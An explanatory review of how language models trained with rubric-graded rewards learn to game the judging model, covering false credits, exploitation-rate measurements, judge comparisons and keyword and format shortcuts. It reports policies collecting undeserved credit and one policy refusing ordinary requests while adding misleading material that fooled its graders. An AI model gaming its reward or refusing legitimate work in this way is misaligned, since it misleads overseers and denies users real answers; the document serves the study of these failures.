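# How language models game rubric-graded rewards in open-ended tasks

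## How a rubric becomes a training reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning is a way to train language models on tasks that no computer program can grade. A second language model, the *judge*, reads each response and marks each criterion as met or not met, using a written list of weighted criteria called the *rubric*. A formula turns the marks into a single number, the *rubric reward*, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* because it amounts to a rule that turns prompts into responses.

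The rubric reward is only a proxy for the quality of an answer, and a policy can learn to raise it without answering any better. *Rubric gaming* means raising the reward in ways that do not improve what the rubric's writers wanted to measure. The term does not imply that the policy intends to game the rubric, and people disagree about where ordinary compliance with a rubric ends and gaming begins.

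### Tasks without an answer key

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the response receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. In mathematics and programming, an ordinary program can compute the score by comparing the final answer with an answer key or running the code against a set of tests. Such rewards are inexpensive and need no human graders. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on the mistakes these programs make, that many researchers also assumed the rewards would be hard to game.

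A parent's question about a child's fever has no answer key. Two good replies may have almost no sentences in common, and an accurate reply can still leave out the one warning that mattered. Explaining a field of research or writing a short story raises the same difficulty. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the quality of such answers depends on correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and reasoning. Comparing strings of text doesn't measure any of these qualities.

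The older remedy is a reward model, a network that learns from many human choices between pairs of responses to predict which one people would prefer. It works for any task, but it combines every reason for a preference into one score. Wolfe observes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that developers lose control over which qualities count, and reward models also tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. A rubric lists the qualities in writing, so people can read and change them.

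Researchers used written criteria in training some years before the word "rubric" became common. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the practice to Constitutional AI (2022), which used a fixed list of principles to guide a model's feedback on responses, and to Rule Based Rewards (2024), which turned natural-language rules into rewards for safe behaviour. In 2025 researchers began to train on a separate rubric for every prompt. The best-known template for this was HealthBench, an evaluation benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, or roughly ten per conversation.

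In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same format for training. They had language models write rubrics from reference answers for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the resulting scores. For comparison, they trained another policy on a judge's ratings from 1 to 10, given without a rubric. The best rubric-trained policy beat it by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench result may overstate the improvement because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the final answers, so a policy that had merely adapted to GPT-4o-mini's grading tendencies would also have scored higher. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because it has an answer key, but the gain there is much smaller.

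In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated checklists of yes/no questions for 130,000 instructions from real conversations and gave each question an importance weight from 0 to 100. A judge scored two responses to each instruction, and they trained the policy to favour the higher-scoring one. The policy improved on all five benchmarks. In early experiments, however, it sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. The researchers suspected reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed reward, so they added a requirement to every checklist, at the maximum weight, that the response address the request directly.

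### One training step

One of the medical rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues published shows what the judge has to work with. The question concerns a 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg whose blood is dangerously acidic, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer computes a full deficit of 780 milliequivalents and recommends giving only about 150 at first, because rapid correction is risky. The rubric has seven items:

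- applying the right formula (5 points)
- recommending about 150 milliequivalents (5)
- explaining why the first correction is only partial (4)
- showing the arithmetic (3)
- using the patient's data accurately (3)
- interpreting the base deficit, a laboratory measure of the acidity (2)
- failing to mention the risks of overcorrection (−1)

In the standard setup, each training step begins by giving the policy a prompt without the rubric. The policy then writes a group of responses to that prompt, sampled with enough randomness that they differ. Gunjal et al. and Mahmoud et al. both used groups of 16 in their experiments.

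The judge then receives the prompt, one response and the rubric. In the set-up of Mahmoud and colleagues, it returns a short explanation and a true-or-false verdict for every criterion. Its instructions require a response to satisfy every part of a criterion, but if the criterion lists examples after "such as", one of them is enough. When a criterion describes a fault, the judge reports whether the fault is present, and the formula applies the penalty.

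Write $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ for the verdict, 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it does not. Mahmoud and colleagues compute the reward as

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A response earns points for each desirable criterion it meets and each fault (a criterion with a negative weight) it avoids. The reward is the points earned divided by the points available, so it lies between 0 and 1. If no weights are negative, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Gunjal and colleagues got the same effect by phrasing pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation") and giving them positive weights.

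The bicarbonate rubric has 23 points available. Under the formula, a response that does everything except recommend the dose earns 18 points and a reward of 0.78, even though the question asked for the dose. Any weighted sum lets a response make up for missing one criterion by meeting others. In the best variant in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the judge instead read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. This avoids hand-tuned weights but hides how the judge weighed the criteria against each other.

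The last part of the step turns rewards into changes in the policy. Most of the work on rubric rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath* for training on mathematics. Older methods train an additional network to estimate how good a response to a given prompt is likely to be, so that the procedure can tell a better result from a worse one than expected. GRPO drops that network and compares each response with the others in its group. The *advantage* of response $i$ is

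$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of that response, $\bar R$ the average reward in the group and $s$ the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token (word or piece of a word) in the response receives this same value. The update makes the tokens of responses with positive advantages more probable and those of responses with negative advantages less probable. A limit on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting away from a reference model keep the process stable.

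Because each response is scored relative to the others in its group, the absolute level of the reward does not matter. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves that any divisor shared by the whole group cancels out of the advantage, so dividing by the available points only makes the numbers easier to read. The policy learns nothing from a prompt if all the responses score the same, but if the scores differ, dividing by the standard deviation rescales the differences, even slight ones, to a standard size.

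### What one false credit does

Suppose a rubric has four criteria worth 10, 5, 5 and 5 points, 25 in all, and the policy writes four responses. Response D is the weakest and meets only one of the 5-point criteria. The judge then makes one mistake and gives D a *false credit*, marking the 10-point criterion as met when it is not.

| Response | Points truly earned | Reward | Advantage | Reward with the false credit | Advantage with the false credit |
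|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |
| B | 5 + 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |
| C | 10 + 5 | 0.6 | +1.41 | 0.6 | +1 |
| D | 5 | 0.2 | −1.41 | 0.6 | +1 |

With correct verdicts the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.141. The update encourages C, discourages D and leaves A and B alone. The false credit lifts D to 0.6, which raises the mean to 0.5 and shrinks the standard deviation to 0.1. Now the update encourages D exactly as strongly as C. It also discourages A, which really did meet the 10-point criterion, and B along with it. (These figures divide by the number of responses when computing the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by one fewer changes the sizes and not the signs.)

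A false credit on one of the 5-point criteria would have done less harm here, since D would have risen only to 0.4 and remained below the mean. But once a policy has learned most of a rubric and its responses score nearly alike, a false credit on even a trivial criterion can determine which response is reinforced most. If 15 of the 16 responses in a group have the same reward and one has slightly more, that one receives an advantage of about 3.9 (the square root of 15) whether it leads by 0.01 or by 0.5.

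A single mistake of this kind does little damage over thousands of steps if the next mistakes fall on other responses at random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when random errors do become fatal. They considered a simpler reward, pass or fail, and let $J$ be the probability that a good response passes minus the probability that a bad one does. If $p$ is the probability that the policy writes a bad response, then under GRPO, on average,

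$$\dot p=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

with $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the spread of the rewards. Everything after the minus sign is positive except possibly $J$, so $J$ alone fixes the direction. While good responses pass more often than bad ones, bad responses die out, only more slowly than with a perfect checker. If bad responses pass more often, training makes the policy worse. Experiments on Python programming tasks with artificial errors showed the predicted reversal at $J=0$. The tolerance is less generous in practice than the equation suggests: Gupta and Joshi cite a model that collapsed when 30% of the questions had their rewards flipped, where $J$ is still 0.4.

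Judges make systematic errors. If a judge tends to give false credit to responses with a certain feature, such as a particular opening phrase, each update makes that feature more common in the next group of responses, and the judge makes the same mistake more often. An error that is rare at first can grow this way. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that whether a policy can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs at the start. In one controlled arithmetic experiment they summarize, the policy reached 0.6% accuracy when trained with a checker that gave false credit for "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. The policy did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The experiment planted its error deliberately, so how often real judges give false credit has to be measured separately.

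### Optimizing an imperfect proxy

Rubric rewards inherited this problem from earlier kinds of reward. Goodhart's law, an adage from outside machine learning, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard and had it label pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimized policies against the smaller models. As optimization continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

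For reinforcement learning they fitted the gold score with the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions). The constant $\alpha$ describes how much early optimization pays and $\beta$ how quickly the return wears off, and the curve peaks where $\log d=\alpha/\beta-1$. Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. A penalty on distance, of the kind GRPO also uses, acted only like stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

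In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to fit the reward model and $K$ is the permitted divergence. The divergence worth allowing therefore grows only with the logarithm of $M$, so each tenfold increase in comparisons raises it by the same modest amount. The law does not apply directly to rubrics, because they are not fitted to comparisons.

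The same rise and fall occurs with rubric rewards. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics and tested it every 20 steps on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 prompts with physician-written rubrics. Two judges graded the same responses. The verdicts of the *training judge*, GPT-4o-mini, produced the reward during training. The *reference judge*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is stronger and roughly twenty times more expensive, and took no part in training. Both scores rose until about step 240. The reference score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. With science questions, the reference score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

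A reference judge is also a language model and can be wrong, so the size of the gap between the two scores proves little. The shape of the curves is better evidence. A judge that is always too strict by the same amount would lower its whole curve, but it would not make that curve fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's strictness could change as the policy's style changes, so they also looked at the responses. They found that the late ones consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

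When the decline starts depends on the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues trained two medical policies that differed only in the training judge and tracked their scores on HealthBench. With GPT-4o-mini, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B it kept improving and finished at about 0.316. The runs lasted only a few hundred steps, so it is unclear how the score under the more accurate judge would change with longer training.

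### Wrong verdicts and incomplete rubrics

A response can get a high score it doesn't deserve because the judge is wrong about a criterion, or because the response meets the criteria and is still a worse answer. A judge that never erred would prevent only the first problem.

The bicarbonate question can illustrate both judge error and an incomplete rubric. Suppose a response advises "a cautious initial amount" without giving a figure, and the judge marks the criterion requiring about 150 milliequivalents as met. This is judge error, and anyone who checks the verdict against the response can see it. Now suppose another response correctly gives the formula, dose, reasons and risks, but adds a false claim about a different drug and several paragraphs the doctor did not need. The rubric is incomplete because no criterion covers the other drug or the length, so every verdict is right and the response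 still gets a reward of 1.0.

Mahmoud and colleagues, who drew the distinction between judge error and incomplete rubrics, test for each separately. They detect judge error by keeping the responses and rubric fixed and replacing the training judge with a panel of three strong models from different developers. Since nothing else differs, any disagreement comes from the judging. They detect incomplete rubrics by asking strong judges which of two responses is better, without showing them the rubric, and checking whether the choice agrees with the rubric scores. Neither test checks the judgments against ground truth, so both would miss a flaw that all the models overlook.

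The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A stronger judge gives fewer false credits but applies an incomplete rubric just as faithfully as a weaker judge does. Fixing an incomplete rubric requires changing the criteria or how they are combined. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that policies trained on a weighted sum of criteria learned to make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones, much as the answer without a dose still scores 0.78. Their answers covered more relevant points but became less appropriate than the untrained model's, as measured by physicians' criteria kept out of training. In medicine and dialogue, changing only how the criteria were combined was enough to alter this decline, while in science their wording mattered too.

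Some cases are hard to classify as either a judge's error or a flaw in the criterion. Yang and colleagues describe a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary and so satisfies "well-organized" whatever the content. That criterion is too vague to settle whether the judge should have refused the credit or the criterion asks for too little.

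## Learning the mistakes of a weak judge

Random errors in a judge's verdicts would mostly slow a policy's learning. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the effect of the errors that real judges make. They trained policies against a weak and a strong judge on the same rubrics, and had three other models check the verdicts throughout training. Under the weak judge, a growing share of the policies' new credits was for criteria they had not met.

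### The two judges and the panel

All four main policies started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. Two trained on 12,519 medical prompts and two on 19,806 science prompts, all for five passes through the data. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large machine-generated collection. In each domain, GPT-4o-mini judged one policy during training, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, judged the other. All other settings were the same, so any difference between two policies in the same domain comes from the judge or from chance. Chance is a real possibility because the researchers had the budget for only one run of each kind.

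The reference judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which worked from the same grading instructions as the training judges. To choose the training judges, Mahmoud and colleagues had several candidates grade the untrained policy's responses to 1,000 prompts in each domain. They then compared each verdict with the panel's majority vote:

| Candidate judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | False credits, medicine | False credits, science |
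|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 90.4% | 7.7% | 8.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% |

In the remaining cases, the judge refused a credit that the panel would have given. Every candidate judge made this mistake less often than it gave false credits. The percentages are shares of all criteria, so they understate how often a credit the policy receives is false. According to the panel, the untrained policy earned about 25% of the available points in medicine and 30% in science. If it met about the same share of criteria, roughly a third of the credits GPT-4o-mini gave in medicine were false before training began, and roughly two fifths in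 science. For GPT-OSS-120B, the same estimate is a little under a fifth in both domains.

These figures depend on the panel being right. Each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of criteria, but models can agree because they make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that the nine were worth about two independent votes.

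Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also compared the judges with medical and scientific experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each domain as met or not met. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which has a maximum of 100 and gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 and GPT-OSS-120B about 80, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. These scores support ranking GPT-4o-mini below the rest, but they give no reason to trust the panel over GPT-OSS-120B, so the panel may be wrong when those two disagree. The experts graded responses from older GPT-4 models, and agreement could differ on responses from a policy trained against a judge.

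### The exploitation rate

A policy's reward can rise because its answers improve or because it collects more false credits, and usually both happen at once. Mahmoud and colleagues separate the two with a measure they call the *exploitation rate*. They compute it every 25 training steps:

1. The current policy answers a fixed set of 300 test prompts, and the training judge grades the responses.
2. The researchers pick out the newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge credits now but did not credit 25 steps earlier.
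3. The three panel members grade the same responses. A new credit counts as incorrect only if all three reject it.
4. The exploitation rate is the weight of the incorrect new credits divided by the weight of all new credits.

In symbols,

$$E=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k\,J_k}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k}$$

where the sums run over every criterion of every test prompt, $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Suppose the training judge newly credits three criteria worth 5, 4 and 3 points, and all three panel members reject the one worth 4. The exploitation rate is then 4/12, or 33%. If even one panel member had accepted that criterion, the rate would have been zero.

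The measure covers only new credits because the untrained policy already meets some criteria and receives some false credits. A rate computed over all credits would mix these with the effects of training. Requiring a unanimous panel makes the measure conservative, and Mahmoud and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on the share of incorrect credits. It could still be too high if all three panel members wrongly reject the same criterion.

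A policy that has learned nothing from the judge's mistakes would still have a rate above zero. Its responses to a prompt vary between checkpoints, so borderline criteria move in and out of credit, and judges make many of their mistakes on borderline cases. A change in the rate during training is therefore more informative than its level. The rate can also climb because the policy has fewer real improvements left to make while false credits continue at the same pace, which still means that a growing share of what the judge newly rewards is error.

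### What happened during training

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training judge's scores went up steeply in both domains, but the panel's did not keep pace. In medicine the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. In science it went from 0.302 to 0.357 by step 250 and got no higher. The training judge's score was at its highest at or near the end of every run, so a developer watching only that number would have had no reason to stop. (Mahmoud and colleagues also describe a warning sign that needs no outside judge, based on the probabilities the policy assigns to its own responses.)

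With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The training judge's score and the panel's rose together. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge reduces exploitation without eliminating it. But because the rate stayed flat and a little under a fifth of this judge's credits were probably false before training, much of the remaining rate may be the judge's ordinary error rather than exploitation the policy learned.

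HealthBench, which uses its own rubrics and GPT-4.1 as the grader, is a check from outside this set-up. The gap described earlier between the two medical policies' HealthBench scores took time to appear. Both policies started at 0.214, and they were still close at step 100, when the one trained with the weak judge scored 0.255 and the one trained with the strong judge scored 0.266.

More capable policies had the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These policies wrote better answers, according to the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The researchers did not train the larger policies with the strong judge or on science prompts.

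Yang and colleagues, who also trained against GPT-4o-mini, found that smaller policies received more false credits. Late in training on medical prompts, GPT-4o-mini gave credit that the stronger judge denied on 40% of all test criteria for a policy with 8 billion parameters, and on 58% for one with 1.7 billion. One likely reason is that a smaller policy meets fewer criteria, so the judge has more chances to give credit by mistake.

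### Where the false credits came from

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted all 53,447 incorrect new credits from the four main runs by the type of mistake the training judge made. For each credit, GPT-5.4 received the criterion, the training judge's reason for accepting it and the panel's reasons for rejecting it, and wrote one sentence on what the training judge had failed to enforce. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, then assigned each sentence to a category.

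One criterion they reproduce can illustrate all the categories. It requires a response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The responses below are invented.

**Part of a compound criterion (36.0%).** The judge marks a criterion as met when the response satisfies only half of it. For example, a response states that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass but never mentions dilution, which the criterion also requires. Nearly all the cases in this category were like this. In the rest, the response gave an incomplete list, such as two symptoms when the criterion asked for three.

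**Implied content counted as stated (34.6%).** For example, a response says that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy because blood volume expands. Someone who knows the physiology can infer that plasma must increase faster than red cells. The judge infers this too and credits the response with stating it. Errors of this kind make up about half of the category. In the other half, the response makes the main claim but omits a reason, contrast or qualification that the criterion also requires.

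**Matching at the wrong level of detail (29.4%).** In most of these cases, the judge accepted a general statement on the right topic in place of the specific claim in the rubric. An example would be accepting a response that says pregnancy causes major changes in the blood and circulation. In the other cases, the judge accepted a related but different concept, which would be like crediting a statement that the heart pumps more blood.

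In every category, the judge accepts less than the criterion requires. Training against such a judge does little to make a policy exact, because a vague or incomplete statement can earn as many points as the full one and is easier to get right.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many of these false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but both judges' false credits were split among the categories in nearly the same proportions. These proportions also hardly changed between medicine and science or over the course of training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the mistakes reflect a general difficulty of judging against rubrics rather than blind spots specific to either model.

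The rubrics may account for much of the similarity. About half of the rubric weight in the medical sample goes to criteria that demand a specific statement. If a judge wrongly credits such a criterion, the response must have given only part of the statement, implied it or said something close to it, so the categories cover almost every possible mistake. The sorting method also removes detail, because GPT-5.4 was instructed to leave out the subject matter and describe only the logical structure of the mistake. If one judge tended to wrongly credit confident phrasing and the other tidy headings, both mistakes could be sorted under "wrong level of detail". The stable shares show that the two judges are lenient in the same broad ways, but the policies may still have used different wording to exploit each.

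Splitting compound criteria into separate items would address at most the first category, a little over a third of the false credits. The judge could also grade one criterion at a time. *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests judges on individual criteria for following instructions, found that this improved accuracy, as did explicit reasoning before the verdict, but widely used judges such as GPT-4o still struggled with the hard cases. Mahmoud and colleagues, whose judges graded a whole rubric at once, also tried single criteria on the medical responses that experts had graded, but agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

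### Judges that reason before they score

GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4o-mini differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied one difference, whether the judge reasons before giving its score. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. Some of these models gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do from examples of the gold-standard judge's reasoning. The smaller judges then supplied the rewards for training three policies for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold-standard judge evaluated the results.

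All of these judges gave each response a single score from 0 to 9 and did not grade separate criteria, so most of the results are only indirect evidence about rubric rewards.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge learned to game it. Most of them eventually got the top score of 9 from the training judge while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. Liu and colleagues tried non-reasoning judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. With larger judges, the gold-standard score peaked higher and fell later, but it still fell. With the 14-billion-parameter judge, they also tried four strengths of a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and none solved the problem.

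They also gave this judge a rubric for each prompt, written by the gold-standard judge. On a fixed set of ordinary responses, the rubrics raised its agreement with the gold-standard judge from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but the policy still learned to exploit its mistakes.

Reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to give much better results. The gold-standard judge's scores rose along with the training judge's, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. But when Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from one of these policies, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it refused ordinary requests and added misleading material that made the refusal look like the correct response. They rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to warn about this pattern, but it still gave such responses high scores.

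The same responses also misled a judge that was not used in training. The Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark uses a judge, here GPT-4.1, to compare a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative-writing prompts, ahead of the much more capable Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored 39.1% on the harder, mostly technical prompts. Policies trained from the other two models did not match its results.

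A training judge that closely imitates the gold-standard judge also copies its weaknesses. When a policy exploits one of them, both judges' scores rise, so comparing the scores does not reveal the problem. The gold-standard judge is the same model that Mahmoud and colleagues used as their strong training judge. Their evidence is less vulnerable to this problem because three models from different developers checked the responses and the HealthBench scores also improved. However, their runs lasted fewer than 500 steps, and the Llama policy's scores rose sharply only after at least 700. The set-ups differ too much to compare steps exactly, but a policy that has not found a strong judge's weaknesses after a few hundred steps may still find them later.

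Reasoning alone did not produce the difference between the judges. Liu and colleagues trained some reasoning judges only by reinforcement learning, without examples of the gold-standard judge's reasoning, and policies gamed them much as they gamed the non-reasoning judges. Judges that wrote more reasoning also worked better for training. Those averaging about 43 tokens did worse than those averaging about 200, and the best averaged nearly 1,000.

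A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of responses poorly predicted whether policies trained with it would keep improving. The non-reasoning judge with rubrics agreed with the gold-standard judge more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (89.7 against 85.9), but only the policies trained with the reasoning judge kept improving when scored by the gold-standard judge.

### What a better judge is worth

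Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, come to a more favourable conclusion about inexpensive judges. They trained Qwen3 policies with 12 different judges on medical, legal and financial rubrics, then had three leading models grade the results. To measure a judge's accuracy they used F1, which is high only if the judge gives few false credits and misses few deserved ones. The table gives some of their results on the hard HealthBench prompts:

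| Training judge | F1 of the judge | Score of the 8-billion-parameter policy | Score of the 1.7-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 4 small | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

Training with Gemma 4 26B as the judge produced policies at least as good as training with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Nearly half the credits Mistral 4 small gave were false, yet the larger policy trained with it still improved from 0.16 to 0.27. But the small policy trained with LFM2 24B, a poor judge, ended up writing responses about one token long. Policies trained with Qwen3 8B fell below their starting point even though this judge was as accurate as Gemma 4 26B by F1, and Plesner and colleagues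 could not determine why.

An average error rate may leave out what matters most about a judge's errors. In experiments with planted errors, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that neither the overall error rate nor the difference in pass rates that Rad and colleagues call $J$ predicted whether the errors would delay learning, stop it or make the policy collapse.

A judge's accuracy can also change while the policy trains. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. The agreement figures in both judge tables above come from fixed sets of responses, so they may overstate the judges' accuracy late in training.

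Training length probably explains much of the apparent conflict between the results of Plesner's group and Mahmoud's. The medical runs in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* ended after about 100 steps. At that point in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the policies trained with the weak and strong judges were only 0.011 apart on HealthBench, and the weak-judge policy was still improving. The two groups used similar learning rates but different policies and judges. Plesner and colleagues note that they did not test specifically for reward hacking or show that their results hold for longer training. Their evidence supports using a cheap judge for a short run but doesn't show what would happen after several hundred steps.

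Plesner and colleagues estimate that grading 1,000 HealthBench responses costs about \$133 with Claude Opus 4.6 and \$0.45 with Gemma 4 26B. Opus graded one criterion at a time and reasoned for longer, but most of the difference comes from its higher price per token. A medical training run like those of Mahmoud and colleagues, with 16 responses to each of 12,519 prompts over five passes, requires about a million gradings. At these prices, they would cost about \$133,000 with Opus and \$450 with Gemma, and more with longer rubrics. Developers who run the judge on their own hardware need computing time instead. Liu and colleagues used 32 graphics processors for the policy and another 32 for the reasoning judge.

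A cheap judge can still be accurate. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel of Mahmoud and colleagues on more than 90% of criteria, well ahead of GPT-4o-mini, and it was the cheapest judge for which Plesner and colleagues listed a price, at \$0.08 per 1,000 responses. However, both Gemma models were better training judges in Plesner and colleagues' comparison, where the larger policy scored 0.34 with either of them and 0.28 with GPT-OSS-20B.

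Training with the most expensive judges might reduce false credits further, but none of these studies used its reference judge to supply the training rewards, so there is no direct evidence of how much it would help. Incomplete rubrics would also remain a problem. When the panel members compared medical answers without a rubric, they usually preferred the untrained policy's answers, even to those of the policy trained with the strong judge.

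## Matching keywords, phrases and formats instead of content

Automated essay graders had this problem well before anyone trained language models on rubrics. The American organization Educational Testing Service (ETS) scores essays with a program called e-rater. The program measures features that tend to accompany good writing, such as rare words, long words and long paragraphs, and adds them up with weights fitted to scores given by human readers.

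Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, describes how he and three undergraduates exploited this in 2014 by writing a program that turns up to three keywords into an essay of grammatical nonsense. Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to a practice site for the Graduate Record Examination, a graduate school admissions test, and 16 received the top score of 6. One of them called theatre "both a generous atelier and a scrofulous contradiction". Fourteen of the 16 had between 950 and 999 words, close to the site's limit.

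In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, ETS researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) got similar results on a larger scale. They ran 106,239 nonsense essays through e-rater, and most received a 4 or a 5. The essays' perfect spelling, transition words, varied sentences and sophisticated vocabulary each added to the score. The vocabulary was so strange that its measurements did not overlap with those of real essays, but a weighted sum does not check whether its inputs are plausible.

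Cahill and her co-authors then built a detector that separated the nonsense from real essays without error and flagged fewer than 100 of about 435,000 actual exam essays. Perelman replied that no student could use his program during an exam anyway. But students can memorize rare words and pad their paragraphs, and he expected the detector to miss such essays. For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) had already invited experts to fool the scoring program, and repeating the same paragraphs many times was enough.

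### How a surface feature spreads

Students usually learn such tricks from a teacher or a coaching school, but a policy can pick them up from training alone. Its responses to a prompt vary at random, and now and then one has a feature that happens to raise its score from the judge, perhaps a closing offer of further help. If that response scores a little above the rest of its group, GRPO reinforces all of it, including the closing offer.

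How soon this begins depends on how often the feature occurs by chance, because the judge's preference affects training only in groups where some responses have the feature and others don't. If 1% of responses end with the offer, about 15% of groups of 16 contain at least one such response, so training has many chances to reinforce it. If only one response in 1,000 ends that way, the figure is below 2%. Once nearly all responses end with the offer, the habit is hard to lose, because a rare response without it scores below its group's average and training discourages it.

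Models learn to game a criterion faster when it recurs across prompts. In the medical part of RubricHub, the collection that Yang and colleagues trained on, a rubric has about 30 criteria on average. Some apply to a single question, while others, such as "uses clear language" or "well-organized", recur across many prompts. A run of 600 steps went through the data about 1.3 times, so a criterion specific to one prompt affected training only once or twice. A generic criterion can affect it at nearly every step. Once the model finds a shortcut that satisfies a generic criterion, training reinforces that shortcut on all the prompts that share the criterion.

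The judge need not make a mistake for this to happen, because some criteria reward surface features outright. One rubric that Yang and colleagues reproduce is for a question about the typical age of children with nursemaid's elbow, a common elbow injury. Among its 16 criteria are these:

- the exact phrase "ligament laxity"
- two technical names for the condition, each at least twice
- a separate section with the title "Upper Age Limit"

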